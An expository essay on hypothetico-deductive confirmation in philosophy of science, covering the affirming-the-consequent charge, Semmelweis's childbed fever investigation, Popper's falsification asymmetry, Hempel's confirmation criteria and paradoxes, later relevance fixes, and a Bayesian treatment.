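# Hypothetico-deductive confirmation and the charge that it affirms the consequent

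## Testing a theory by its predictions, and why success does not prove it

Scientists using the hypothetico-deductive (H-D) method test a hypothesis by deducing a prediction from it and checking the prediction by observation. Descriptions of the method go back at least to the English philosopher William Whewell in the 1840s. A failed prediction refutes the hypothesis by a valid form of argument. But if the prediction comes true and the scientist counts this in the hypothesis's favour, the argument has the form of a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Philosophers of science still disagree about how serious this well-known logical defect is.

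A seventeenth-century case illustrates the steps. Suction pumps could lift water no higher than about 34 feet. Galileo's pupil Torricelli proposed that air has weight, and that its pressure on the surface of the well pushes the water up the pump barrel. Nobody could observe that directly. But mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so if Torricelli was right, the same pressure should hold up a column of mercury 34/14 feet high, or about 29 inches. Torricelli filled a glass tube with mercury and upended it in an open vessel of mercury, and the column settled at about 30 inches. Carl Hempel tells this story in *Scientific Inquiry*, a chapter of his 1966 textbook *Philosophy of Natural Science*, and also describes a later test. Pascal's brother-in-law Périer carried the apparatus up a mountain about 4,800 feet high, where less air presses down from above, and found the column more than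 three inches shorter.

H stands for the hypothesis under test (the air has weight and presses on the well), K for the background assumptions used with it (mercury is 14 times as heavy as water, the top of the tube holds no air), and E for the predicted observation. H yields a figure for the height of the column only in combination with K. In Wesley Salmon's account of the method in *The Problem of Induction*, the scientist accepts the particular conditions in K as true for the time being, so only the truth of H is at issue. A false E then counts against H, and a true E confirms it "to some extent".

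With K taken for granted, the two possible outcomes lead to two arguments.

| Modus tollens (valid) | Affirming the consequent (invalid) |
|---|---|
| If H then E | If H then E |
| Not E | E |
| Therefore not H | Therefore H |

Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* offers an everyday example. Whenever Socrates rises early, he is in a foul mood. A friend finds him in a foul mood and concludes that he rose early. But Socrates may instead have slept until noon and quarrelled with a neighbour. A form of argument is invalid if there is even one possible situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. If the friend instead finds Socrates cheerful and concludes that he did not rise early, the inference is valid, because a day on which Socrates rose early and was cheerful would make the first premise false.

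A deductively valid argument is one whose conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. Salmon explains that this is because the conclusion only restates all or part of what the premises already contain. An ampliative argument has a conclusion that goes beyond its premises, so true premises can lead to a false conclusion. For example, someone might infer that all the black balls in an urn taste of licorice because every black ball drawn so far has. Adding the premise that any two balls of the same colour in this urn have the same flavour makes the argument valid, but nobody has checked that premise beyond the balls already drawn, so the doubt now applies to the premise. Affirming the consequent can be repaired in the same way. Adding the premise "nothing but H would have led to E" makes the inference to H valid, but the argument is then only as good as that premise.

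### Semmelweis and childbed fever

In Hempel's main example, that premise would have been false. Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian-born physician, worked at the Vienna General Hospital from 1844 to 1848. In 1844 childbed fever killed 260 of the 3,157 mothers in the hospital's First Maternity Division, or 8.2 per cent. The adjacent Second Division took in almost as many women, but far fewer of them died of the fever.

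| Year | Deaths, First Division | Deaths, Second Division |
|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 8.2% | 2.3% |
| 1845 | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| 1846 | 11.4% | 2.7% |
| 1848 | 1.27% | 1.33% |

Some of the proposed causes could be ruled out without an experiment. If overcrowding explained the difference, the First Division should have been more crowded than the Second. It was less crowded, partly because patients tried desperately to avoid it. Another popular explanation was "epidemic influences", vague atmospheric changes spreading over whole districts. These should have affected both divisions and the surrounding city, yet for years the Second Division was spared, and hardly a case occurred elsewhere in Vienna. Even women who gave birth in the street on their way to the hospital had a lower death rate than the First Division's average.

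Semmelweis had to intervene to test other hypotheses. To reach dying patients in the First Division, a priest walked through five wards behind an attendant ringing a bell, and one conjecture held that this terrified the women and made them more likely to fall ill. If that was true (H), deaths should fall if the priest came silently by a roundabout route (E). Semmelweis arranged this, but deaths did not fall. Women in the First Division also gave birth lying on their backs, while those in the Second lay on their sides. Semmelweis, "like a drowning man clutching at a straw", had the First Division adopt the side position to see whether this mattered, but mortality did not change. He could therefore reject both hypotheses by modus tollens.

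An official commission had meanwhile blamed the deaths on injuries from rough examinations by the medical students, who all trained in the First Division. The hospital halved the number of students and cut their examinations to a minimum. Mortality declined briefly and then rose higher than ever. If the hospital had stopped counting during the decline, the prediction that fewer examinations would lower mortality would have counted as true, even though the hypothesis behind it was mistaken.

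The clue came early in 1847. A student's scalpel punctured the finger of Semmelweis's colleague Kolletschka during an autopsy, and Kolletschka died with the symptoms of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that "cadaveric matter" had poisoned Kolletschka's blood, and that doctors and students who came to the wards straight from the dissecting room were carrying the same matter to the patients on their hands. If that was right, destroying the matter chemically should prevent the disease. Semmelweis ordered the students to wash in a solution of chlorinated lime before each examination. Deaths promptly began to fall, and in 1848 the First Division's rate was 1.27 per cent. (The Second Division's rate also halved between 1846 and 1848. Hempel does not comment on this, and an order to medical students would not by itself explain it.)

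The hypothesis had other successes. Midwives attended the Second Division, and their training included no dissection. Women who had given birth before they arrived were seldom examined, which explained the low death rate after street births. And the newborns who caught the fever all had mothers who had contracted it during labour.

But the first version of the hypothesis, which Hempel says treated cadaveric matter "essentially as the one and only source of the disease", was false. Semmelweis and his associates later disinfected their hands carefully and examined a woman in labour who had a festering cervical cancer, then examined twelve other women after only routine washing. Eleven of the twelve died of childbed fever. No corpse was involved, so Semmelweis widened the hypothesis to include "putrid matter derived from living organisms". So the hand-washing argument had two true premises and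 a false conclusion. Further successes did not make it valid, because the form remains invalid even when a whole list of true predictions replaces the single E.

The test could not expose the error because the wider hypothesis also implies that washing off cadaveric matter will save lives. The false part seems to have been the word "only". The prediction about hand-washing never depended on that word, so the evidence may have supported the rest of H. But the H-D method as stated so far tests H as a whole and has no rule for dividing that support among its parts.

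### Popper's charge and the asymmetry

In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper (1934) describes testing much as Hempel does but denies that successful predictions confirm a theory. In section 3, he says that scientists deduce predictions from the theory and statements already accepted, preferring predictions that the currently accepted theory contradicts, and compare them with experiment. A failed prediction refutes the theory, while success means that the theory has passed "for the time being" and a later test may still overthrow it. Popper denies that success confirms a theory because he holds, in section 6, that inferring theories from singular statements verified by experience is "logically inadmissible".

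Neither section uses the name "affirming the consequent", nor does section 22 of Popper's later book *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983), where he defends the point at greatest length. The label comes from other writers, including Hempel, who applies it to the Semmelweis case. According to the blog post *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, Campbell sets out the argument for Newton's theory in the same form: if the theory is true, the tides, the path of Mars and the flight of a cannonball will follow certain patterns; they do; therefore the theory is true. A university teaching page, *Confirmation and Refutation of Theories*, uses the label to present Popper's own view.

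Popper's objection is a little stronger than the charge of affirming the consequent. Affirming the consequent is a fault of form, but a few arguments of that form have conclusions that do follow from their premises, because E happens to entail H as well. (If a triangle has three equal sides, it has three equal angles; this one has three equal angles; so it has three equal sides.) When H is a law of nature, E cannot entail H, because of what Popper calls the logical form of universal statements.

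The law that all swans are white can be written ∀x(Sx → Wx), which says that for any x, if x is a swan, x is white. An observation report is singular, meaning that it concerns one thing, as in Sa ∧ Wa, "a is a swan and a is white". Any number n of such reports could be true even if there were one more swan, a black one that nobody had seen, and the law would then be false. The reports therefore do not entail the law, however large n is. A single report of a black swan, Sb ∧ ¬Wb, contradicts the law, because the law implies Sb → Wb and b is a swan that is not white. Semmelweis's first version was also a universal statement, since it traced every case of childbed fever to cadaveric matter. A few deaths from another source could refute it, but no number of successful predictions could have established it.

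For existential statements, the asymmetry between proof and refutation is reversed. "There is a black swan", ∃x(Sx ∧ ¬Wx), follows from the report about b, but no number of white swans refutes it, because there may always be a black one somewhere else. The reversal occurs because the statement is equivalent to the negation of the law (if "black" means "not white", as in the formula), so whatever refutes one proves the other.

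Critics of Popper argued that because falsifying a statement also verifies its negation, the difference between falsification and verification is only verbal. Popper accepts the premise as trivially true but denies that the conclusion follows. For him, the asymmetry is in how a finite set of observation reports bears on a law. Some such set, if true, would refute the law, but none would establish it. Popper adds that science needs the universal statements. "Everything of this kind has property P" entails "a has P", which entails "something has P", and neither entailment holds in reverse. The stronger, universal statement can explain particular events, whereas "there exists a sea-serpent" explains nothing and does not indicate where to look.

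Some scientific statements are harder to classify. "There exists an element with the atomic number 72" is existential, but Popper counts it as testable because it belongs to a theory that indicates how to find the element. "Every event has a cause" combines universal and existential forms, and Popper counts it as untestable because failing to find a cause may only mean that it is well hidden.

A more practical objection is that the observer may have been wrong about the black swan, so the refutation is no more certain than a proof would have been. Popper grants that no falsification is ever quite certain. But whether a report is true is a separate question from what follows if it is. Even if every report of a white swan were known to be correct, the reports would not imply that all swans are white.

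### What the charge defeats

People who say that a true prediction E favours a theory H may mean different things. They may mean that E proves H, or that E makes H probable, perhaps probable enough to accept. Or they may mean only that E gives H more support than it had before, though H may still be improbable.

A lottery shows how evidence can make a hypothesis more probable without proving it or even making it more likely true than false. A thousand tickets carry the numbers 000 to 999, and H is the hypothesis that ticket 417 wins. H implies E, that the winning number ends in 7. Someone watching the draw announces that it does. The holder of ticket 417 would be wrong to conclude that it has won, or even that it probably has, since a hundred tickets end in 7. But the ticket's chance of having won has risen from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, so the holder has good reason to be more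 hopeful.

The fallacy charge defeats only the claim that a successful prediction proves a theory. An argument is invalid if its premises could be true and its conclusion false, and anyone who claims only probability or support has already conceded that possibility. *Revisiting Inductive Confirmation in Science* (2024), an article in the journal *Philosophies*, points out in a note that any non-deductive argument is invalid if judged as a deductive one. An old quip says that logic textbooks explain the fallacies in their first part, on deduction, and commit them in their second, on induction, but this depends on judging induction by the standard for deduction. The quip is usually attributed to the American philosopher Morris Cohen, though Salmon repeats it without naming anyone.

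The H-D method is only partly deductive, so appealing to deduction does not remove the difficulty. Scientists do deduce E from H and K, but Salmon observes that H is a premise in this step, whereas the purpose of the test is to reach a verdict on H, which requires an inference with H as its conclusion. That second inference cannot be deductive, because a body of data is generally compatible with several hypotheses that contradict one another, and a consistent set of observations cannot entail them all.

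The weaker claims therefore survive the charge, but that does not make them true. Hempel holds that favourable results give a hypothesis "at least some support", on the grounds that each test could have led to its rejection. Semmelweis's hypothesis did run that risk. Popper also stresses the risk but concludes much less from it. He allows that a hypothesis that passes its tests is "corroborated", meaning that it has a good record, but denies, on grounds separate from the fallacy, that it has become even probable. Moving from "H could have failed and did not" to "H is now better supported" requires a further principle about evidence. Salmon, following the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, explains why such principles are hard to defend. If an ampliative argument could be justified deductively, it would not be ampliative, and an ampliative justification would be circular.

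### Two recent replies about form

Some philosophers deny that confirmation ever had the fallacious form. Kenneth Aizawa (2025), in *Disconfirmation is not modus tollens*, argues that Hempel and Popper misread the word "if". They treat it as the material conditional of symbolic logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. On that reading, it can be true that if someone eats an ice cream, the sun is 93 million miles away, although the two are unrelated. Scientists usually mean something causal, as in "if Jones eats all this ice cream, she will get sick". On this view, Semmelweis was tracing the physical consequences of cadaveric matter on the hands. The success of the washing supported his hypothesis because the hypothesis explained it, and the epidemic theory lost support because it could not explain why one division suffered and the other did not. Philosophers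 call such reasoning, from evidence to what would explain it, abduction.

This is a plausible description of how Semmelweis thought, but it does not remove the fallacy. If eating all the ice cream causes sickness without exception, it still follows from Jones's not being sick that she did not eat it all. It still does not follow from her being sick that she did, because she may have the flu. If anything, the causal reading weakens refutation, because many causes work only when nothing interferes. If the conditional means only that eating all the ice cream makes Jones sick when nothing interferes, she could have eaten it all and stayed well.

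The appeal to explanation helps Aizawa's case, but abduction is itself ampliative. The first version of Semmelweis's hypothesis, for example, explained the fall in deaths, the street births and the pattern among the newborn, but it was false. Aizawa also finds it uncharitable to read scientists as committing a simple fallacy. This is a little unfair to Hempel, who called it a fallacy to argue that a true prediction proves H, but immediately added that such a prediction gives H some support.

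*Revisiting Inductive Confirmation in Science* keeps the conditional and tries to recast the argument as enumerative induction, the familiar inference from "all examined Fs are Gs" to "all Fs are Gs". This is easy when H is itself a simple generalisation. If H is "all swans are white" and E is "all observed swans are white", then "if H then E" is a trivial truth, and the step from E to H is an ordinary enumerative induction. Most theories are not like that. General relativity does not generalise from the slow shift in Mercury's orbit that it predicts. For such cases the article generalises over the predictions themselves:

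1. If H and K, then E.
2. E.
3. All examined predictions of H and K are true.
4. Therefore all predictions of H and K are true.
5. Therefore, probably, H and K.

The step from (3) to (4) is enumerative induction, so it carries the usual risk that a later case may not fit the pattern. Semmelweis's hypothesis had passed every check described so far when the twelve women fell ill.

The step from (4) to (5) is harder to defend. It goes from "all the theory's predictions are true" to "the theory is true". This is not a generalisation from examined cases, since (4) already covers every case. The inference has this form: if H and K are true, all their predictions are true; all their predictions are true; therefore H and K are true. That affirms the consequent again, with the whole set of predictions in place of one. Two theories could agree on everything observable and disagree about what lies behind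 it, and then (4) would hold for both while at most one of them was true. The article's defence is that, within modern empirical science, accuracy about the phenomena gives "massively strong support" to a theory. Perhaps it does, but anyone who doubts that true predictions support theories is asking for a reason to believe exactly that. The article concedes in a note that the argument contains two non-deductive steps, only one of which is enumerative induction, and that H-D confirmation is therefore somewhat weaker than enumerative induction.

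## Hempel's attempt to define when evidence confirms a hypothesis

Hempel wanted rules for confirmation like those of deductive logic, which can be used to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the premises are about. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)* (1945), he observed that scientists usually agree on whether a result favours a hypothesis, but have no explicit theory behind the judgment. He denied that a feeling for evidence settles the matter, because such feelings vary from person to person and often mislead.

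Hempel treats confirmation as a relation between two sentences: a report E of observations of particular objects, such as "a is a raven and a is black", and a hypothesis H. E can confirm H even if E is false, just as an argument can be valid even if its premises are false. Whether to accept H is a further decision. Hempel also asks whether E confirms H before asking how strongly, since anyone who measures support by counting confirming instances must first know what a confirming instance is.

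### Nicod's criterion and the ravens

The French philosopher Jean Nicod had proposed that an F that is G favours the law "all Fs are Gs", and that an F that is not G counts against it. Hempel adds that anything that is not an F is neutral.

Nicod's criterion does not apply to hypotheses of other forms, such as "some virus causes polio". A worse fault is that its results depend on how a hypothesis is worded. "All ravens are black" and "all non-black things are non-ravens" are logically equivalent, since both rule out only non-black ravens, but the criterion treats them differently.

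| Object | "All ravens are black" | "All non-black things are non-ravens" |
|---|---|---|
| Black raven | Confirms | Neutral |
| White raven | Disconfirms | Disconfirms |
| Black shoe | Neutral | Neutral |
| White shoe | Neutral | Confirms |

There is even an equivalent wording that nothing could confirm: "any raven that is not black both is and is not a raven". Hempel therefore required that whatever confirms a sentence also confirm every equivalent sentence. Scientists freely swap equivalent wordings when they derive predictions, and it would be absurd if a prediction had good support under one wording and none under another.

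A positive instance of a hypothesis about pairs of things can even refute it. One such hypothesis is "whenever two people do not both admire each other, the first admires the second and the second does not admire the first". If Ann admires Bob and Bob does not admire Ann, the pair is a positive instance. But the hypothesis covers pairs in either order, and with Bob first it requires Bob to admire Ann, which he does not. Hempel still thought it safe to say that a positive instance confirms a hypothesis about single objects.

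That modest assumption leads to the ravens paradox. A white shoe, a red pencil and a yellow cow are all positive instances of "all non-black things are non-ravens", so they confirm that sentence. By the equivalence requirement, they also confirm "all ravens are black".

Hempel considered and rejected two changes to how logicians write general laws. The first was to add to "all ravens are black" the claim that ravens exist, so that it would no longer be equivalent to the sentence about non-black things. But some laws concern extreme conditions that may never occur, so they cannot include a claim that their subject exists. The second was to restrict the law to ravens, but scientists also apply laws to things outside the class the law names. For example, a chemist who knows that all sodium salts burn yellow can hold an unknown substance in a flame, see no yellow, and conclude that it contains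 no sodium salt.

In the end Hempel accepted the strange conclusion and tried to explain why it seems strange. Suppose someone holds a piece of pure ice in a colourless flame, and the flame does not turn yellow. As support for the law about sodium salts, this looks worthless. Now suppose the tester does not know what the substance is, sees no yellow, and only afterwards finds by analysis that it contains no sodium salt. That does look like support, because the analysis could have gone the other way. With the ice, the tester knew beforehand that there was no sodium salt in it, so the law was safe whatever the flame did. Hempel concludes that we should judge E as if it were all the evidence we had, and then the white shoe does confirm. (Probabilistic accounts mostly agree that it confirms, but less than a black raven does.)

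The flame example is convincing, but it seems to support a slightly different conclusion. The two cases differ only in what the tester already knew, which suggests that a definition of confirmation should include background knowledge rather than set it aside.

### Why Hempel rejected confirmation by prediction

Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, considers a definition much closer to the H-D method, the "prediction criterion". Under this criterion, a report confirms H if one part of the report follows from the rest together with H, but not from the rest alone. For example, the report "This is a metal, someone heated it, and it expanded" confirms "all metals expand when heated", because the expansion follows from the other two statements and the hypothesis.

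Hempel accepts this for laws that connect one observable feature with another, but most scientific laws are not of this kind. One of his examples concerns plane-polarised light, whose vibrations all lie in one plane. When such light passes through quartz, the plane rotates by an angle that depends on the thickness of the quartz. To predict anything from this law, a physicist must first establish that a given ray is plane-polarised, and no finite set of observations entails that. The physicist accepts it because observations confirm it. Deriving new predictions from old observations therefore already requires confirmation, so defining confirmation as successful prediction would be circular.

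The problem can arise even when every word in H is observational. Consider "any object that attracts every piece of iron also repels something". However many pieces of iron an object has attracted, it does not follow that it attracts them all, so we can never use the hypothesis to derive a prediction from such observations. Even if we could, the prediction "this object repels something" would not specify which thing it repels.

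This circularity may not trouble a working scientist, who can include "this ray is plane-polarised" in K when using the H-D method. It matters for Hempel because he wanted to define confirmation from scratch.

Another objection comes from conditions that Hempel thought any definition of confirmation should meet. According to the entailment condition, if E entails H, then E confirms H. According to the special consequence condition, if E confirms H, then E confirms everything that H entails. The prediction criterion violates the special consequence condition, because H may yield a prediction that a weaker consequence of H does not. It instead satisfies the converse consequence condition, according to which, if E confirms H, then E confirms every hypothesis that entails H. Scientists sometimes reason this way, for example when they count evidence for Kepler's laws of planetary motion as evidence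 for Newton's law of gravitation.

But nobody can hold all three conditions. Let E be any observation and X any sentence at all.

1. E confirms E, by the entailment condition, because E entails itself.
2. E confirms "E and X", by the converse consequence condition, because "E and X" entails E.
3. E confirms X, by the special consequence condition, because "E and X" entails X.

In Hempel's example, E is "a is a raven" and X is Hooke's law, which says that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. Seeing a raven would confirm Hooke's law, so Hempel gave up the converse consequence condition. He explained that the Newton example is appealing because the weaker law is essentially a special case of the stronger one, whereas a statement about a raven is not a special case of anything about springs.

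This choice left Hempel without a general principle that allowed a successful prediction to count in favour of the whole theory behind it. Sprenger (2020), in *Hempel and Confirmation Theory*, notes that physicists first tested general relativity through its prediction that massive bodies bend light. Counting the success of that prediction in favour of the whole theory means reasoning from a consequence to something stronger.

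Hempel also required that a consistent E never confirm two hypotheses that contradict each other. He saw a difficulty with this consistency condition, since a finite set of measurements fits many different curves and it seems natural to say that the data confirm each of them. According to Sprenger, Hempel admitted in a 1965 postscript that the condition might be too strong.

### The satisfaction criterion

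Under Hempel's own definition, E directly confirms H if E entails the "development" of H for the objects that E mentions. The development is what H would amount to if only those objects existed.

Suppose E is the evidence that a is a black raven and b is a white shoe. The development of "all ravens are black" for these objects is "if a is a raven, a is black, and if b is a raven, b is black". E entails the first half because a is black and the second because b is not a raven, so E confirms that all ravens are black.

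The criterion also works for more complicated hypotheses. If E mentions only Eve and Frank, then "everybody likes somebody" becomes "Eve likes Eve or Frank, and Frank likes Eve or Frank". A report that they like each other entails this and so confirms the hypothesis. No finite report could prove or refute "everybody likes somebody" if the number of people is unlimited. Popper admitted only refutable hypotheses into science, and Hempel thought this too restrictive because it excludes most hypotheses that combine "all" with "some".

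E also confirms whatever follows from the hypotheses that it directly confirms. A white swan directly confirms "all swans are white", so it also confirms that the next swan will be white. Hempel proved that the definition meets the entailment, consequence and consistency conditions.

However, the definition does not fit Hempel's own explanation of the ravens, a point Sprenger credits to Branden Fitelson and James Hawthorne. Suppose we already know that an object is a shoe and then see that it is white. By Hempel's reasoning about the ice, this observation should tell us nothing about ravens. But the criterion depends only on what E and the background knowledge entail, and adding knowledge never removes an entailment, so the white shoe still confirms that all ravens are black.

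Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher whom Hempel thanks for the idea behind the criterion, found a more damaging problem. An object is grue if it is green and examined by a chosen time T, or blue and not examined by T. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so they are all grue too. A report of these emeralds therefore confirms "all emeralds are grue" just as directly as it confirms "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, those not examined by T will be blue. If the definition used purple instead of blue, the same report would equally support the prediction that they will be purple.

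Sprenger says that this breaks Hempel's consistency condition. Strictly, it does not, because both hypotheses can be true if every emerald is examined by T. But Hempel's criterion still has a problem. Every emerald in the report was examined by T, so by the same criterion the report also confirms that all emeralds are examined by T.

Goodman argued that words like "grue" can't be ruled out because their definitions mention a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on the words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined by T and green otherwise. Then "green" means grue if examined by T and bleen otherwise, so for someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word with a time in its definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Confirmation* (2013) adds that ordinary kinds have thresholds too, since water changes its state at zero degrees. Goodman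 proposed favouring words with a record of successful predictions. That may well be right, but it relies on a word's history, whereas Hempel had hoped that logical form would be enough.

The satisfaction criterion is also too strict when the hypothesis and the evidence are stated in different vocabularies. Newton's law of gravitation is about forces, masses and distances, while an astronomer's report may describe spots on a telescopic image. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, when H and E share only logical words, E cannot entail the development of H, so E is neutral under Hempel's definition. Yet telescopic sightings were crucial evidence for Newton's law. Hempel had assumed that scientists could replace every theoretical term with a definition in observational terms. This assumption is a little odd, because he had rejected the prediction criterion for failing to handle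 the polarisation of light, which nobody can see directly.

### The H-D definition and irrelevant additions

Later philosophers went back to prediction and put the background assumptions into the definition. In the version that Sprenger (2011), in *Hypothetico-Deductive Confirmation*, gives, E confirms H relative to K if three conditions hold:

1. H and K are consistent with each other.
2. H and K together entail E.
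3. K alone does not entail E.

Sprenger illustrates it with Thomas Young's double-slit experiment, in which light passes through two slits in an opaque plate and falls on a screen. H is the hypothesis that light behaves like a wave. K describes the apparatus and includes the fact that waves sent through two slits produce an interference pattern. E is the pattern of light and dark bands on the screen. H and E don't need to share any vocabulary, because K connects them.

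The definition also blocks the simple derivation of the ravens paradox. "All ravens are black" does not entail that a given object is a white shoe or that it is a black raven, so neither observation confirms the hypothesis when K is empty. If K states that the object is a raven, finding that it is black confirms the hypothesis. If K states that the object is not black, finding that it is not a raven also confirms it, as when a grey bird that might have been a raven turns out to be a crow. But if K states that the object is a shoe, finding out its colour does not confirm the hypothesis, which entails nothing about the colour of shoes. Hempel wanted to reach the same conclusion about the ice.

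The hypothetico-deductive (H-D) account does less well on some of Hempel's conditions. Observing a black swan proves that there are black swans, but does not H-D-confirm that hypothesis, because the hypothesis does not entail that this particular bird is a black swan. Observing a million white swans does not H-D-confirm that the next swan will be white, because a statement about the next swan entails nothing about the earlier ones.

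Philosophers disagree about whether Goodman's paradox about emeralds is a problem for H-D confirmation. If K states that an emerald is among those examined by T, then "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both entail that it is green, so its being green confirms both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the H-D definition does not really avoid the paradox. Sprenger (2020), in *The Paradoxes of Confirmation*, replies that the paradox does not arise, because H-D confirmation assesses how a hypothesis has performed in past tests and was never meant to guide expectations. Both are right about the logic, but Sprenger's reply works only for people who, like Popper, do not want confirmation to tell them what to expect. H-D confirmation does not help anyone else decide whether to expect emeralds first examined after T to be green or blue.

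The H-D definition has its own problem. If H and K entail E, then H, K and any statement X also entail E, since adding a premise to a valid deduction leaves it valid. So whenever E confirms H, it also confirms "H and X", provided X is consistent with H and K. By this definition, the double-slit pattern confirms "light is a wave and the Earth is a disc". The false word "only" in Semmelweis's hypothesis raises a less extreme form of the same problem.

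Additions to the evidence cause similar trouble. H and K entail "the bands appear or the Eiffel Tower is 324 metres high", so the truth of that sentence confirms that light is a wave. Yet someone could establish that the sentence is true just by measuring the tower.

### Attempts to require relevance

The Dutch philosopher Theo Kuipers thought the disc example was acceptable. The pattern confirms the conjunction, but it does not confirm "the Earth is a disc" by itself, because that statement and K do not entail the pattern. Only the part about light gains support of its own. This is correct, and it removes much of the absurdity. But the only reason the disc claim gains no support is that H-D confirmation does not pass from a hypothesis to its consequences. For the same reason, a million white swans do not support a prediction about the next one.

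Kuipers's reply also assumes that we know how to divide a hypothesis into parts. "Light is a wave and the Earth is a disc" is equivalent to "the Earth is a disc, and if the Earth is a disc, light is a wave". If we divide the hypothesis this way, neither part yields the prediction alone, and the claim that the Earth is a disc seems to contribute as much to the prediction as the other part does.

Gerhard Schurz tried to exclude irrelevant material with a replacement test. The deduction of the double-slit pattern remains valid if we change "disc" to "cube" or anything else, so the premises contain something irrelevant and the pattern does not confirm the conjunction. The claim about the Eiffel Tower's height fails the corresponding test for conclusions, since we can replace it with any other claim. Schurz counts E as confirming only when neither the premises nor the conclusion contains replaceable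 parts.

This test depends on wording, which was the original complaint against Nicod. "a is F" passes as a conclusion from "everything is F", but the equivalent "a is F or a is F" fails, because we can replace one of its two Fs with any other predicate and the conclusion still follows. Schurz therefore requires H and E to be in a standard form first, broken up into their shortest relevant consequences. Gemes (1998) shows in *Hypothetico-Deductivism* that even this doesn't always exclude irrelevant claims. The example starts with the theory that humans are exactly the rational beings and water is exactly H2O, then adds the absurd claim that humans are exactly water. We can rewrite the enlarged theory so that deducing the evidence requires every premise. Finding that a rational being is human and that some H2O is water, along with similar findings, then confirms the whole theory, including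 the absurd claim.

Schurz also wanted a black raven to confirm "all ravens are black" without using K. He therefore added a rule that a report that confirms H still confirms it after being strengthened, as long as the report remains consistent with H. Gemes finds that, under this rule, a report of one raven of unstated colour and one thing that is neither black nor a raven confirms both "all ravens are black" and its negation.

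Ken Gemes's own proposal is to divide the theory up before asking what the evidence supports. The basic idea in Gemes (1993) is that evidence confirms only the axioms needed to derive it, when the theory is in a natural form. Gemes explains "natural" using the content parts of a statement. B is a content part of A if A entails B and every way of making B true can be extended to a way of making A true. (A "way of making B true" settles only the facts that matter to B.) "Light is a wave" is a content part of the conjunction about light and the disc. "If the Earth is a disc, light is a wave" is not, because one way of making it true is for the Earth not to be a disc, which makes the conjunction false. This rules out the awkward division above, so the pattern confirms the claim about light and nothing about the Earth.

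Sprenger objects that some theories have no natural division of this kind, and that the definition is complicated and hard to interpret. He proposes testing a theory as a whole instead. Roughly, E confirms the theory only if the theory divides into content parts that together entail it and, for each of these parts, the failure of some part of the prediction would have counted against it. No result of Young's experiment would have counted against the claim about the disc, so the experiment does not confirm the conjunction.

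Suck-Jung Park found a different kind of counterexample to Gemes's definition. Suppose a theory consists of "all dogs are mammals" and "if Lassie is a mammal, it is raining in Seoul", and let K be "Lassie is a dog". Given K, the theory predicts rain in Seoul, and the prediction needs both axioms, so under the definition rain in Seoul confirms that all dogs are mammals. Gemes (2005) replies in *Hypothetico-Deductivism* that the support is relative to the theory as well as to K, and that the oddity comes from the strange axiom about Lassie. This reply is fair, but it makes the definition depend on people not putting strange axioms into their theories.

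Gemes's approach does have the considerable advantage of blocking the three-line proof that any E confirms any X. The proof fails at its second line, because E now confirms only the E part of "E and X". Gemes can therefore restore the special consequence condition. A white swan then confirms "all swans are white", and through it the prediction that the next swan is white, without also confirming Hooke's law.

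Even so, Gemes thinks H-D confirmation accounts for only some cases of confirmation. Suppose Smith owned the murder weapon, left the only fingerprints on it, and had a motive. These facts support the hypothesis that Smith did it, but the hypothesis does not entail any of them. Statistical hypotheses raise the same difficulty. The hypothesis that each electron from some apparatus has a 50 per cent chance of having spin up does not entail that half of any particular batch will have it, so finding that half do cannot H-D-confirm the hypothesis.

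## How much a true prediction counts: corroboration and probability

Bayesian philosophers of science treat confirmation as a rise in probability. They write P(H) for the probability of H before the test and P(H|E) for its probability given E, taking K for granted throughout. They can then calculate how much a true prediction supports a hypothesis. Popper thought no such calculation could give anyone a reason to believe a theory.

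### Bayes's theorem

By definition, P(H|E) is P(H and E) divided by P(E). If H entails E, then "H and E" is true in exactly the cases where H is true, so

P(H|E) = P(H) / P(E).

Dividing a positive number by a number between 0 and 1 makes it larger, so E raises the probability of H whenever P(H) is above 0 and P(E) is below 1. In the lottery, P(H) was 0.001 and P(E) was 0.1, so P(H|E) was 0.01.

To find P(E), we need to know how probable E is if H is true and how probable it is if H is false. Weighting these by the probabilities of H and not-H gives Bayes's theorem in its general form:

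P(H|E) = P(E|H)P(H) / [P(E|H)P(H) + P(E|not-H)P(not-H)].

Suppose that P(H) is 0.1 and that H entails E.

| Probability of E if H is false | P(E) | Probability of H if E is true | Probability of H if E is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.92 | 0 |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and that all 100 pass a test. If half of the 900 false ones also pass, only 100 of the 550 that pass are true. If one in a hundred of the false ones passes, 100 of the 109 that pass are true. A successful prediction is therefore strong evidence only if it would probably have failed had H been false.

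Strict refutation by modus tollens is the limiting case in which H makes E certain, so a failed prediction reduces the probability of H to 0. If H makes E only 95 per cent likely, a failure in the first case leaves H with a probability of 0.005/0.455, or about 0.011.

Alan Hájek and James Joyce explain that a black raven confirms "all ravens are black" much more than a white shoe does because there are far fewer ravens than non-black things. In the problem of irrelevant conjunctions, the double-slit pattern multiplies the probabilities of "light is a wave" and "light is a wave and the Earth is a disc" by the same factor, but the conjunction starts with a lower probability, so its probability rises by less.

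This calculation does not commit the fallacy. It concludes only that H has a certain probability, which follows deductively from the other figures, though it is difficult to say where those figures come from.

### Popper's case against probable theories

In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, Popper argues that nobody can justify an inference from observations to a law. Such an inference needs a principle of induction, a general statement that justifies it. The principle can't be a truth of logic, since the inference would then be deductive, so it must be a universal claim about the world. If we accept it because of past experience, we are making another inductive inference, which needs a higher-level principle, and so on without end. The alternative is to accept the principle independently of experience, as Kant did, but Popper does not think Kant justified this.

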